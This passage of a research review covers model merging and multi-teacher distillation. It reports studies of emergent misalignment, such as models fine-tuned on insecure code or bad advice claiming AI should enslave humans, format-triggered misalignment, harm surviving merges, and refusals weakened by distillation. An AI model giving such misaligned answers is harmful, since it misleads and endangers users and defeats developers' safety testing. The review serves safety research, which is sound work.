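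In *On the mechanistic nature of epistasis in a canonical cis-regulatory element*, Lagator, Paixão and colleagues (2017) measured epistasis, the interaction between mutations, in a stretch of DNA that controls how strongly bacteria express a gene. They tested 141 pairs of mutations with and without a repressor, a protein that switches the gene off. In 58% of the pairs, the interaction changed sign between the two conditions. Most commonly, when the repressor was absent, the two mutations together gave less expression than predicted, and when it was present, they gave more.

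The cause was competition between the repressor and the enzyme that reads the gene, which bind to overlapping parts of the DNA. A mutation can weaken the binding of either or both. Without the repressor, only the enzyme's binding matters. Lagator and colleagues used a physical model of this competition to predict, from the mutations' separate effects, the sign of the interaction and how it depends on the environment. Predicting how a merged model's behaviour depends on the prompt would probably require a similar account of which internal features each prompt activates.

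Other experiments show that even a small change in environment can alter how two mutations interact. In *The Environment Affects Epistatic Interactions*, one double mutant grew less than expected in two of nine environments and more than expected in four. *Emergence and propagation of epistasis in metabolic networks* suggests a general reason. The environment determines which enzymes are active, which can change how two reactions are connected, such as whether they run one after the other or in parallel.

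The format result has a parallel in genetics. *Environmental modulation of global epistasis in a drug resistance fitness landscape* expresses each interaction relative to a mutation's average effect, so a new environment can change this relative value by changing the interaction, the average effect or both. In the format result, the training template mainly changed the total movement.

Lagator and colleagues could see interactions change sign, but the interaction ratio cannot show this because a divergence is never negative. This limits the comparison. The sign is essential for safety because it shows whether a merged model refuses more or less than would be predicted from its parents' updates.

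### From layer to layer

In the companion study, Zhu traced the interaction through the network by applying the four-model subtraction to the activations that enter each layer. About 69% of the interaction leaving a typical layer came from earlier layers, and in the second half of the network each layer increased the interaction it received by about 8%. A small interaction in an early layer can therefore become large near the output.

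Zhu then removed the interaction at one layer and let the remaining layers run. After removal at layer 3 or 8 of 28, the later layers rebuilt at least 99% of it, in almost the same direction, because their weights still contained both updates. Removal at layer 25 left too few layers to do this. Removal there reduced the ratio by 56% for code+safety but increased it by 8% for code+maths. A developer who wants to suppress an interaction by editing activations therefore has to edit a late layer, and even that may not work for every pair.

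### Interaction and damage

Zhu tested whether merged models lose skills because their updates interact, by adding six task vectors with mixing weights of 1.5, far larger than in an ordinary average. The mean score on code prompts fell from about 0.91 for the programming specialist to 0.42 for the merged model. Removing the whole interaction just before the output left the score exactly unchanged for all three seeds. Removing it at every token position raised the score for one seed and lowered it for the other two.

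Reducing the mixing weights helped. In a 7B model with three adapters, the average loss on code fell from 30% with mixing weights of 2 to 15% with 1.5 and 10.5% with 1. Such large updates seem to be enough to break a model even without interacting. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting, because each update's effect can be measured separately before merging. The interaction still determines how far the merged model's outputs depart from an additive forecast, but a departure doesn't necessarily make them worse.

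The six-task merges also show why the ratio is a poor way to choose between merging rules.

| Merging rule | Code score | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 93% |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 77% |
| Plain sum | 0.42 | 64% |
| DARE | 0.18 | 67% |

TIES kept the most skill and had the highest ratio. Zhu and colleagues calculated each ratio in the table with a prediction built from that rule's own version of the single-task updates, so the four predictions differ. When they compared all four rules with one prediction, built from the full updates, the ratios differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, although the code scores differed by 0.6 to 0.9. So the spread in the table comes mostly from the predictions, not the merged models. A prediction from the full updates doesn't suit TIES either, because in a separate two-task test they found that the combined change under TIES was only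 40% to 70% as large as such a prediction assumes, and the shortfall counted as interaction. The distance between the merged model's activations and the specialists' ranked the rules much better.

Neither study measured harmful answers or excessive refusals. The safety updates came from a dataset of safe answers, and the results describe how those updates change token probabilities. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models that each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe model when merged.

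For refusals, the four-model subtraction works better on log-odds than on a divergence, because log-odds keep the sign. In the two-token example the interaction is +1. A negative result would mean that the merged model refuses less than the separate effects predict. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement on plain text and in each template users might send, because a result in one format may not hold in another.

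## Emergent misalignment under merging

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that can follow from narrow harmful training. It is unintended, unlike refusal, which developers usually train on purpose. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for instance claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

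Training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it, for example for teaching. Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A merged model's predicted refusal rate is therefore of little use for predicting its emergent misalignment.

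Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Two parent models can therefore share the broad trait despite different narrow training, so researchers can test what happens to the trait when they merge them.

### Two misaligned parents

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used publicly released adapters that had been trained on bad medical or risky financial advice, for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They averaged each misaligned adapter with a partner, giving the partner a mixing weight of λ and the misaligned adapter 1 − λ. Before averaging, they rescaled the partner in each part of the network to the length of the misaligned adapter, so that λ would be comparable between partners. A judge model then scored answers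 to eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment.

The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after merging, as a percentage of the midparent value if the partner was also misaligned, or of the misaligned parent's own rate if the partner was benign. The last row shows what would remain with a benign partner if the merge averaged the parents' rates.

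| Partner's mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Average of the rates, benign partner | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

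Merging two misaligned models produces a model almost as misaligned as their average. Every result is below 100% of that average, so the small drop in misalignment is probably real. However, every result is calculated from the parents' measured rates, so overestimating those rates could also explain the drop.

Merging a misaligned model with a benign one lowers the rate of misaligned answers far more than averaging the parents' rates predicts. Much of this could be a threshold effect, as with refusal rates. If the parents' rates are 30% and 0.1% and their log-odds combine additively, an even merge would have a rate of 2%, only 7% of the first parent's rate.

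The same reasoning explains why a shared trait survives. Merging half of the medical update with half of the financial update keeps over 90% of the misalignment, while merging half of the medical update with a benign partner keeps about 1%. If half of the financial update were equally weak, adding the two rates would predict only about 2%. In log-odds, however, two half-strength effects in the same direction can add up to one full-strength effect, with no interaction. The financial adapters may also contribute more than their share, because they are harder to dilute. With a random partner at λ = 0.25, Qwen's financial adapter kept 87% of its broad misalignment and the medical one kept 38%.

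Other studies looked for the common cause inside the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained medical, financial and sports adapters separately on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ranked attention heads by how far each moved the model towards misaligned answers, and three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. Restoring each adapter's top five heads to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one adapter to another recovered 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

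However, the overlap is incomplete. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned from aligned answers in Qwen2.5-32B. After correcting for correlations common to all activations, they found a cosine of only 0.12 between the medical and financial directions, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated training runs on one dataset. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the direction from an insecure-code model did not have this effect. Two parents can therefore give the same kind of bad answer through partly different features, and the merge would still preserve the trait if log-odds are additive.

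### The broad trait fades first

Zhou and Rodolà measured the narrow harm by setting the same eight questions in each adapter's own field. For example, the user asking about making a quick buck became a doctor or a financial advisor, and the bored user was waiting in a hospital or a bank. The medical questions came with the adapters, but Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial ones themselves, and they suggest treating the medical results as the primary evidence.

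Qwen's medical adapter kept 78% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm when merged with a benign partner at a mixing weight of λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.4 it kept 10% and 37%, respectively. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the adapters kept significantly more of their narrow harm than of their broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly less in none. Most of the other six comparisons were at λ = 0.1 or in merges where both behaviours had nearly vanished. The Llama adapters showed the same pattern with two other partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval.

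A developer who merges a suspicious adapter into a benign model and tests only for broad misalignment may therefore approve a model that still gives harmful answers in the field the adapter was trained on.

Zhou and Rodolà attribute the gap to a difference in how the adapter encodes the two behaviours, but different starting rates could also produce it. For example, if the parent gives harmful answers to 80% of the medical questions and 30% of the general ones, and merging lowers the log-odds of both by 2.5, the rates fall to 25% and 3.4%. The merged model then retains 31% of the narrow harm and 11% of the broad misalignment, even though the log-odds of both fell by the same amount. Comparing the change in log-odds on each question would show whether the broad trait is more fragile, though the warning about testing holds under either explanation.

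Something similar happens when developers dilute harmful training data instead of harmful weights. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python strings, training on as little as 20% insecure code led to misalignment rates of 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1.

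In another of their experiments, 20% of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The medical questions in the merging study, like the fishing question, are ordinary questions put in the setting of the harmful data. The behaviour that survives the merge may therefore be partly broad misalignment that now appears only with a medical cue. To find it, a developer has to test the merged model on prompts that resemble each parent's training data. That isn't possible when a parent comes without training records, as many of the models that Dang and Ngo audited did.

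### Shrinking, pruning and merging rules

Zhou and Rodolà also removed parts of the misaligned adapters without merging them with anything else. Keeping only the largest 25% of the weight changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm in Qwen, and 57% and 80% in Llama. Keeping a random 25% preserved almost none of either. The behaviours therefore depend mostly on the large weight changes.

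When they kept random entries, the narrow harm again outlasted the broad misalignment, in all 30 comparisons. They conclude that the adapter stores only the narrow behaviour redundantly, and that merging destroys the behaviours by changing the update's direction, not its size.

A smaller update may be a simpler explanation for these numbers. Zhou and Rodolà don't describe rescaling the entries they kept, so dropping a random quarter of an update also shrinks its average effect by a quarter, as merging with a partner at λ = 0.25 does. The table compares the broad misalignment that remained in each case.

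| Share of the misaligned update left | Qwen, benign partner | Qwen, random entries kept | Llama, benign partner | Llama, random entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 48% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The match is close, so shrinkage alone could account for most of the loss. Zhou and Rodolà also report that scaling an adapter down without merging it supports this explanation. Farn and colleagues' merges similarly restored refusals by applying only part of a fine-tuning update.

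Shrinkage can't explain every result. In one test, Zhou and Rodolà did not rescale the partners. The mathematics adapter gave the usual pattern, but the retrieval adapter removed both the broad and the narrow behaviour at λ = 0.1, when 90% of the misaligned update was still present. The same retrieval adapter had behaved like the other partners when rescaled, so its natural size probably explains this result. The figure of 1% at an even mix therefore can't be used to predict the results of ordinary merges, where the updates are not matched in length.

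The merging rule also affects how much misalignment survives. The table gives the percentage of broad misalignment retained, followed by the percentage of narrow harm, when the model is merged with a benign partner at λ = 0.2.

| Merging rule | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55 / 70 | 44 / 69 |
| DARE | 56 / 76 | 43 / 69 |
| Trimming by size only | 40 / 70 | 37 / 61 |
| DARE followed by TIES | 39 / 59 | 33 / 49 |
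| TIES | 26 / 50 | 14 / 36 |

Linear merging and DARE preserve the most of the adapter's effect, and TIES preserves the least. Trimming alone removes less of it than TIES does, so sign election probably adds to the loss. A developer who wants to dilute a harmful trait might therefore prefer TIES, but it would also weaken any wanted skill in the same adapter. By λ = 0.5, every merging rule had removed nearly all of the effect.

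Small differences between merging rules may be noise, since linear merging of Qwen at λ = 0.25 retained 36% of the broad misalignment in this comparison but 51% in the main experiment, which used about three times as many answers.

Removing only the misaligned part of an update may be harder than diluting the whole update. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a set of activation directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a reckless author from a careful one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but also eliminated the narrow behaviour. Subtracting the corresponding component from a finished adapter's weights did not help. The component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, so this edit may have missed most of what carries the trait.

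### Judges, thresholds and full fine-tunes

All of Zhou and Rodolà's misalignment rates depend on a judge model. Its verdicts agreed well with those of a second judge from another developer (Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One human annotator gave the same verdict on 90% of 62 answers. With different cut-offs for alignment and coherence, between 19 and 22 of the 28 comparisons were significant, and still none reversed. The gap between broad and narrow retention therefore doesn't depend on one cut-off, but this check doesn't rule out different starting rates as the cause.

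A single misalignment rate can also obscure which behaviours survive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours in eight open models after fine-tuning on harmful data. Gemma-4-31B had a small average shift of 0.079, but its shift towards deception was 0.425. Similarly, a merged model with 10% of its parent's overall misalignment could have lost most of the misaligned behaviours but kept much of one.

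Answer length in the training data can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. A benign adapter trained on unusually long or short answers might cause a similar error, but length is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since several unrelated merge partners gave the same result.

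All the parents in these merges were adapters, and full fine-tuning can produce a different trait from the same data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the models trained with adapters gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned models 0.3%. The adapters' weight changes lay along the misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. With bad medical advice, the rates of misaligned answers were similar, at 25% and 22%. Depending on the data, a fully fine-tuned parent may have no broad misalignment to pass on. If it does, the retention figures for adapters may not apply to it.

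### A skill that only joint training produced

Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether merging can create a skill that is weak in both parents. They used activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run the other model on a text, copy its activations from one layer, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in a prompt. A question in plain English follows these tokens, such as whether the text is positive, and the oracle answers in words.

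One parent had trained on classification questions like this one, and the other on questions about a model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before a conversation. A joint oracle had trained on both tasks. For the test, each oracle had to do something none of them had trained for, which was to name a secret word that other researchers had fine-tuned models to hint at without saying.

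The joint oracle named 23.7% of the words, while neither parent exceeded 9.5% and the merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. On classification, one parent matched the joint oracle, and the best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's above-chance score.

Part of the joint oracle's advantage may come from seeing more data. Karvonen and colleagues partly separated the effects of the amount of data and its variety. When they kept the total at 400,000 examples but replaced some with a new kind of task, most scores improved. Increasing the total to a million improved them further.

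To find out why merging failed, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the weighted sum of the parents' updates closest to the joint update, which is called a projection. For example, if one parent changed only the first of three weights, the other changed only the second, and the joint update is (3, 1, 4), the closest weighted sum is (3, 1, 0). It captures 10 of the joint update's squared length of 26, or 38%. No weighted sum can reproduce the 4, because neither parent changed the third weight.

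In the real oracles, the projection captured 37% of the joint update's squared length for Qwen3-8B and 30% for Gemma-2-9B. Allowing separate mixing weights in every module raised these shares only to 40% and 33%. The parents' updates were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, so they did not cancel each other.

A low capture is weak evidence by itself, because two adapters trained on the same data with different random seeds might also overlap little. Comparing two joint oracles would provide a baseline. The behavioural tests are stronger evidence. The projection alone named 9.7% of the words in Qwen, and the remaining part of the joint update, applied alone, named none. Together they are the joint oracle, which named 23.7%. The base model's score is zero, so the four-model subtraction gives

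23.7 − 9.7 − 0 + 0 = 14.0 percentage points

The remainder is useless alone but adds 14 points when the projection is present. As Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it back, accuracy rose almost linearly.

Zhu and colleagues measured a different kind of interaction, by adding two finished updates. In the oracles, no weighted sum of the parents contains the missing component. It arose because the joint oracle trained on both tasks together, so training on one task continued from weights that the other had already changed. TIES isn't limited to weighted sums, but it did no better. Scoring the parents and their merges therefore could not have predicted the joint oracle's skill.

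### Joint training on four kinds of bad advice

Nadaf made a similar comparison for misalignment, training one adapter on a mixture of insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Four other adapters were each trained on a single domain, using that domain's quarter of the same data. Adding these four updates to the base model at full strength produced a merged model based on the same examples as the jointly trained one.

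Nadaf's main measure was how much each model raised the log-probability of fixed misaligned answers to unrelated questions, in nats (natural-log units). The table also shows the change for aligned answers and the difference between the two. The last row is a control trained on four kinds of harmless data.

| | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, harmful data | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.4 |
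| Sum of the four adapters | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 |
| Joint training, harmless data | +115.2 | +77.2 | +38.0 |

Joint training raised the misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the summed updates did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). Simple addition can't account for this excess, because the summed updates gained less than the four adapters' separate gains combined. The separate gains total 472.2 nats, while the summed updates gained only 115.6, less than each of three adapters gained alone.

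The excess is small, however, at about a tenth of the total gain and well below the 47 nats that Nadaf had set in advance as a meaningful size. It also depends on the measure, since joint training scored 9.2 nats below the sum when judged by the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Mixtures of two domains gave an excess of 6.0 nats for finance with sports and about zero for the two pairs that included code.

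The harmless mixture raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, almost as much as the harmful mixture did. Yet a judge found only 1.0% of the harmless mixture's freely written answers misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the harmful mixture. Most of the gain in log-probability, the main measure, therefore has little to do with whether a model misbehaves.

Judged answers do not confirm that combining four domains is worse than using one. The four-domain combination reached 26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for single-domain adapters, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A mixture of only code and financial advice reached 41.0%.

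## Distilling several teachers into one student

Distillation combines models through their outputs instead of their weights. The new model, called the student, learns from text that one or more teacher models generate, or from the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. The teachers correspond to the parent models in a merge, but their weights don't have to be compatible with the student's.

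By 2026 many developers were training separate specialists from one checkpoint and then distilling them into a single model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash instead trained the student on text the specialists had generated. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using MOPD to combine specialists in software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge.

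### Learning from the student's own answers

MOPD repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a training prompt. This is what "on-policy" means.
2. A router picks a teacher, usually from a label that gives the prompt's domain.
3. The teacher reads the student's answer and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next token.
4. A training update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

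The usual measure of the distance between them is the reverse KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. If the student gives token v the probability p(v) and the teacher gives it q(v), then at each position

loss = Σ p(v) ln[p(v)/q(v)]

and training minimises the average over positions. Forward KL swaps p and q.

Suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sure" and "Sorry", and the student gives each 50%. If the router picks a safety teacher that gives "Sorry" 90%, the loss is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The loss falls to 0.04 when the student gives "Sorry" 80%, and to zero at 90%. A programming teacher that gives "Sorry" only 10% would produce the same initial loss, but training would push the student toward "Sure".

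### Why the student need not be an average

The parents and the mixing weights fully determine a linear merge. A distilled student is less constrained, because it can learn to match the safety teacher on harmful requests and the programming teacher on code. The simplest forecast for a trait is therefore the score of the teacher that the router assigns to that trait's prompts, rather than the average of the teachers' scores (the midparent value).

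Sometimes the router sends the same kind of prompt to both teachers at random. If it picks teacher A with probability r, the student's average loss is r times its divergence from A plus 1 − r times its divergence from B. The probabilities that minimise this satisfy

ln p(v) = r ln q_A(v) + (1 − r) ln q_B(v) + constant

For a choice between two tokens, the student's log-odds are then the weighted average of the teachers' log-odds, as in an additive merge. Forward KL leads to the weighted average of their probabilities instead. If the teachers have the same log-odds of refusing a harmful request as the parents in the earlier example, +6 and −2, the student's targets are:

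| Routing of harmful requests | Student's target refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Always the safer teacher | 99.8% |
| Each teacher half the time, reverse KL | 88% |
| Each teacher half the time, forward KL | 56% |
| Always the other teacher | 12% |

The router is used only during training, so a deployed student receives just the prompt. The training loss doesn't directly constrain the student's behaviour on prompts unlike those the router covered. If harmful requests went to the safety teacher and programming tasks to the programming teacher, a harmful request buried in a long programming task could bring out either behaviour. The result depends on the starting checkpoint and on how the student generalises. One remedy is to add a default teacher, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student to teach the areas that no specialist covered.

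### Beam's two experts

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a 501-billion-parameter model that learned from two experts. The agentic expert had trained on reasoning, programming and tool use, and the alignment expert on helpfulness, safety and conversation. A router sent all programming, science and search prompts to the agentic expert, and all safety and conversation prompts to the alignment expert. Instruction-following and long-document prompts went to each expert half the time.

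Reflection first trained the student with supervised fine-tuning on both experts' training data and on text the experts had written. This alone did not recover both experts' performance, so Reflection used MOPD to close the gap.

The student slightly outscored both experts on two skill tests, so its skills are clearly not an average of theirs. It scored 78.7 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, where the experts scored 66.3 and 78.0. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.3, while the experts scored 0.2 and 10.7. It did lose some ground on the programming test DeepSWE, scoring 40.2 compared with the agentic expert's 43.4.

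Safety changed more. Reflection gives the changes only as relative percentages. During reinforcement learning the alignment expert's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and its answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation the first figure then fell by 4.4% and the second rose by 9.9%. Working back from the released model's scores gives approximate rates for each stage. (It is unclear which stage the distillation percentages are relative to, but either reading gives these rates to within about a point.)

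| | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment expert before reinforcement learning | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment expert after reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Beam, after distillation | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Since every safety prompt went to the alignment expert, the simple forecast for Beam is 93% and 74%. The student instead lost over half of the expert's gain in refusals and most of its excess caution. Both changes are towards answering, by about 0.5 and 0.4 in log-odds, as a single general increase in willingness to answer would produce. That increase could come from the agentic expert's influence on other prompts, or from distillation that stopped before the student fully matched the alignment expert. The agentic expert's refusal rate would help to decide between these explanations.

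Reflection also looked for "split-braining", in which a student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on surface features of the prompt. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts, and reasoning held up. But the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues to show behaviour associated with the alignment expert. These tasks measured reasoning rather than refusal, and for safety the more important combination is a harmful request inside an agentic task. Beam's safety training included some of these, so the router covered part of that gap.

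### Do the teachers conflict?

If several teachers train one student in conflicting ways, their effects might cancel. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and three teachers, one each for mathematics, programming and instruction following. Plain MOPD recovered only 35.6% of the teachers' gains over the student's starting checkpoint.

They had all three teachers score every token the student wrote, and measured disagreement as the highest log-probability minus the lowest. The average was 0.126 nats, so for a typical token the highest probability was about 13% above the lowest. Only 0.62% of tokens had a disagreement above 1 nat.

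Gao and colleagues then removed the most disputed 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens from training, and each removal lowered the student's average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Training towards the three teachers' average on undisputed tokens also lowered the score, by 0.8 points. The student may therefore learn some of each specialist's skill from the disputed tokens.

The larger problem was answer length. Instruction-following made up 20.3% of the training prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and programming. Gao and colleagues gave the three domains equal weight, then shifted weight towards domains where the student was still far from its teacher. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before each update. With these changes, recovery rose to 83.4%.

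This imbalance would affect refusals even more. If a fifth of the prompts led to 50-token refusals and the rest to 10,500-token solutions, refusals would make up about 0.1% of the tokens. A developer who averages the loss over all tokens could route every harmful request correctly and still teach the student very little about refusing.

The low average disagreement is also less reassuring for safety than for skills. A safe teacher and a compliant one may differ mainly in the first few tokens, which often determine whether an answer is a refusal. In a 500-token answer, five tokens with a disagreement of 5 nats each add only 0.05 nats to the average.

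### Starting the student from a merge

Because MOPD uses the student's own answers, a teacher can correct only what the student writes. A student that never gets far into a task therefore gives the teacher little useful text to correct.

In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) distilled five specialist teachers into Qwen3-4B and found that how well a skill transferred depended on how its teacher had been trained. With plain MOPD, the student almost matched the finance teacher, which had been trained by reinforcement learning, but failed to learn the tool-use teacher's skill, which came from supervised fine-tuning.

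The solution prepares the student by merging weights. It starts from an even merge of the specialists and checks recovery in each domain after every 25 updates. Wherever recovery is 60% or less, it adds 0.3 times the task vector of that domain's specialist to the student, and then distillation continues.

| | Tool-use score | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 5.3 | 0% |
| Plain MOPD | 7.9 | 42.8% |
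| Even merge, then MOPD | 11.4 | 53.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then MOPD | 31.6 | 59.0% |
| Repeated merging during MOPD | 69.3 | 86.9% |
| Specialist teachers | 66.7 | 100% |

The effect of a task vector depended strongly on how far the student had already trained. Adding the same total amount of each vector at the start gave 79.0%, while adding it after distillation gave only 23.3%, less than distillation alone.

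Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, combined six specialists in a 35-billion-parameter model for the company Kuaishou. The specialists had moved far from their shared checkpoint. Their full recipe recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the method of Kim and colleagues, 42.3% for TIES merging and 30.0% for plain MOPD.

Recovery was 91.3% before a short final repair stage. The table shows how far recovery fell when Liang and colleagues removed one part of the recipe.

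| Change | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Start from the shared checkpoint, not a merge | 71.4% |
| Use random prompts, not those that only the specialist solves | 77.4% |
| Average the loss over all tokens, not equally over teachers | 60.7% |
| Remove the frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher | 60.8% |

The frozen copy taught the student on prompts that the original checkpoint could already answer. Without it, the student's probabilities drifted from their starting values throughout training. A similar teacher might preserve refusals that no specialist covers, if the starting model still refuses. A merged starting model may already have lost some of those refusals.

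Xie and colleagues question whether MOPD is worth the compute. When they tuned each method separately on four models, ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' correct answers was about as accurate as MOPD, which took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours to train. For Qwen3-8B, the best weight merges recovered about 99% of the teachers' gain with no training.

The distance between the specialists and their checkpoint may explain why these results differ so much. Xie and colleagues used only teachers trained with reinforcement learning, which Liang and colleagues say tends to keep specialists close to the checkpoint. Merging works well when the specialists are close to the checkpoint and poorly when they have moved further away.

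In the Qwen3-8B results, fine-tuning on teacher answers lowered the average score on tests outside the teachers' domains by 3.0 points in one group of tasks and 2.0 in the other. With MOPD, which trains on the student's own answers, the average fell by 0.8 in the first group and rose by 0.6 in the second. If refusal and other traits that nobody is trying to transfer behave like these skills, training on the student's own answers should disturb them less. This is a guess, because the main results in these four studies cover skills, not refusal.

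### One teacher for safety and one for skill

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) test safety more directly in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries (SQL) mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. They then repaired the compromised model with two teachers, using the original model for harmful prompts and the compromised model for SQL prompts. Despite the title, the published loss is a forward KL on fixed examples, not on the student's own answers.

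They repeated the repair with a clean SQL specialist in place of the compromised model, and with the safety teacher alone. In the table, SQL accuracy and the first column of harmful answers were measured with a minimal prompt template, the same one used for both the harmful training and the repair.

| Model or teachers | SQL accuracy | Harmful answers, minimal template | Harmful answers, chat template |
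|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 18.6% | 1.7% |
| Compromised model | 60.3% | 62.7% | 26.6% |
| Repaired, original and compromised teachers | 60.7% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Repaired, original and clean SQL teachers | 69.2% | 25.3% | 2.4% |
| Repaired, original teacher only | 56.3% | 23.0% | 1.9% |

The student trained with both teachers nearly matched the original model on harm and the compromised model on SQL. The average of the two teachers' scores would be about 41% harmful answers and 30% SQL accuracy. Removing the SQL teacher lowered SQL accuracy by 4.4 points and hardly changed the rate of harmful answers, so each teacher mainly controlled its own domain. The small drop also shows that the student would have kept most of its SQL skill without that teacher, because it started as a copy of the compromised model.

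The result depends on the prompt template. When Guo and colleagues used the chat template for both the harmful training and the repair, the student gave harmful answers to 2.4% of requests in that template and 19.7% in the minimal one. The original model's rate in the minimal template is 18.6%, so the student had become about as safe as its teacher in each template, although Guo and colleagues describe the 19.7% as a rebound.

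Repair failed when it did not include the template used for the harmful training. When the harmful training used the chat template and the repair used the minimal one, the student still gave harmful answers to 26% to 42% of requests in the chat template, depending on the amount of repair data. The original model's rate was 1.7%. The router covered the right requests, but only in the minimal template, and the safety teacher's influence did not fully carry over to the chat template.

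### How distillation can weaken refusals

A safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student, even when the training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger aligned models into smaller ones that were already aligned. They trained each student on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, using both reference answers and the teacher's output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety benchmarks. All the tests used the chat template.

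| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled in plain text | Distilled in chat template | Fine-tuned in chat template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
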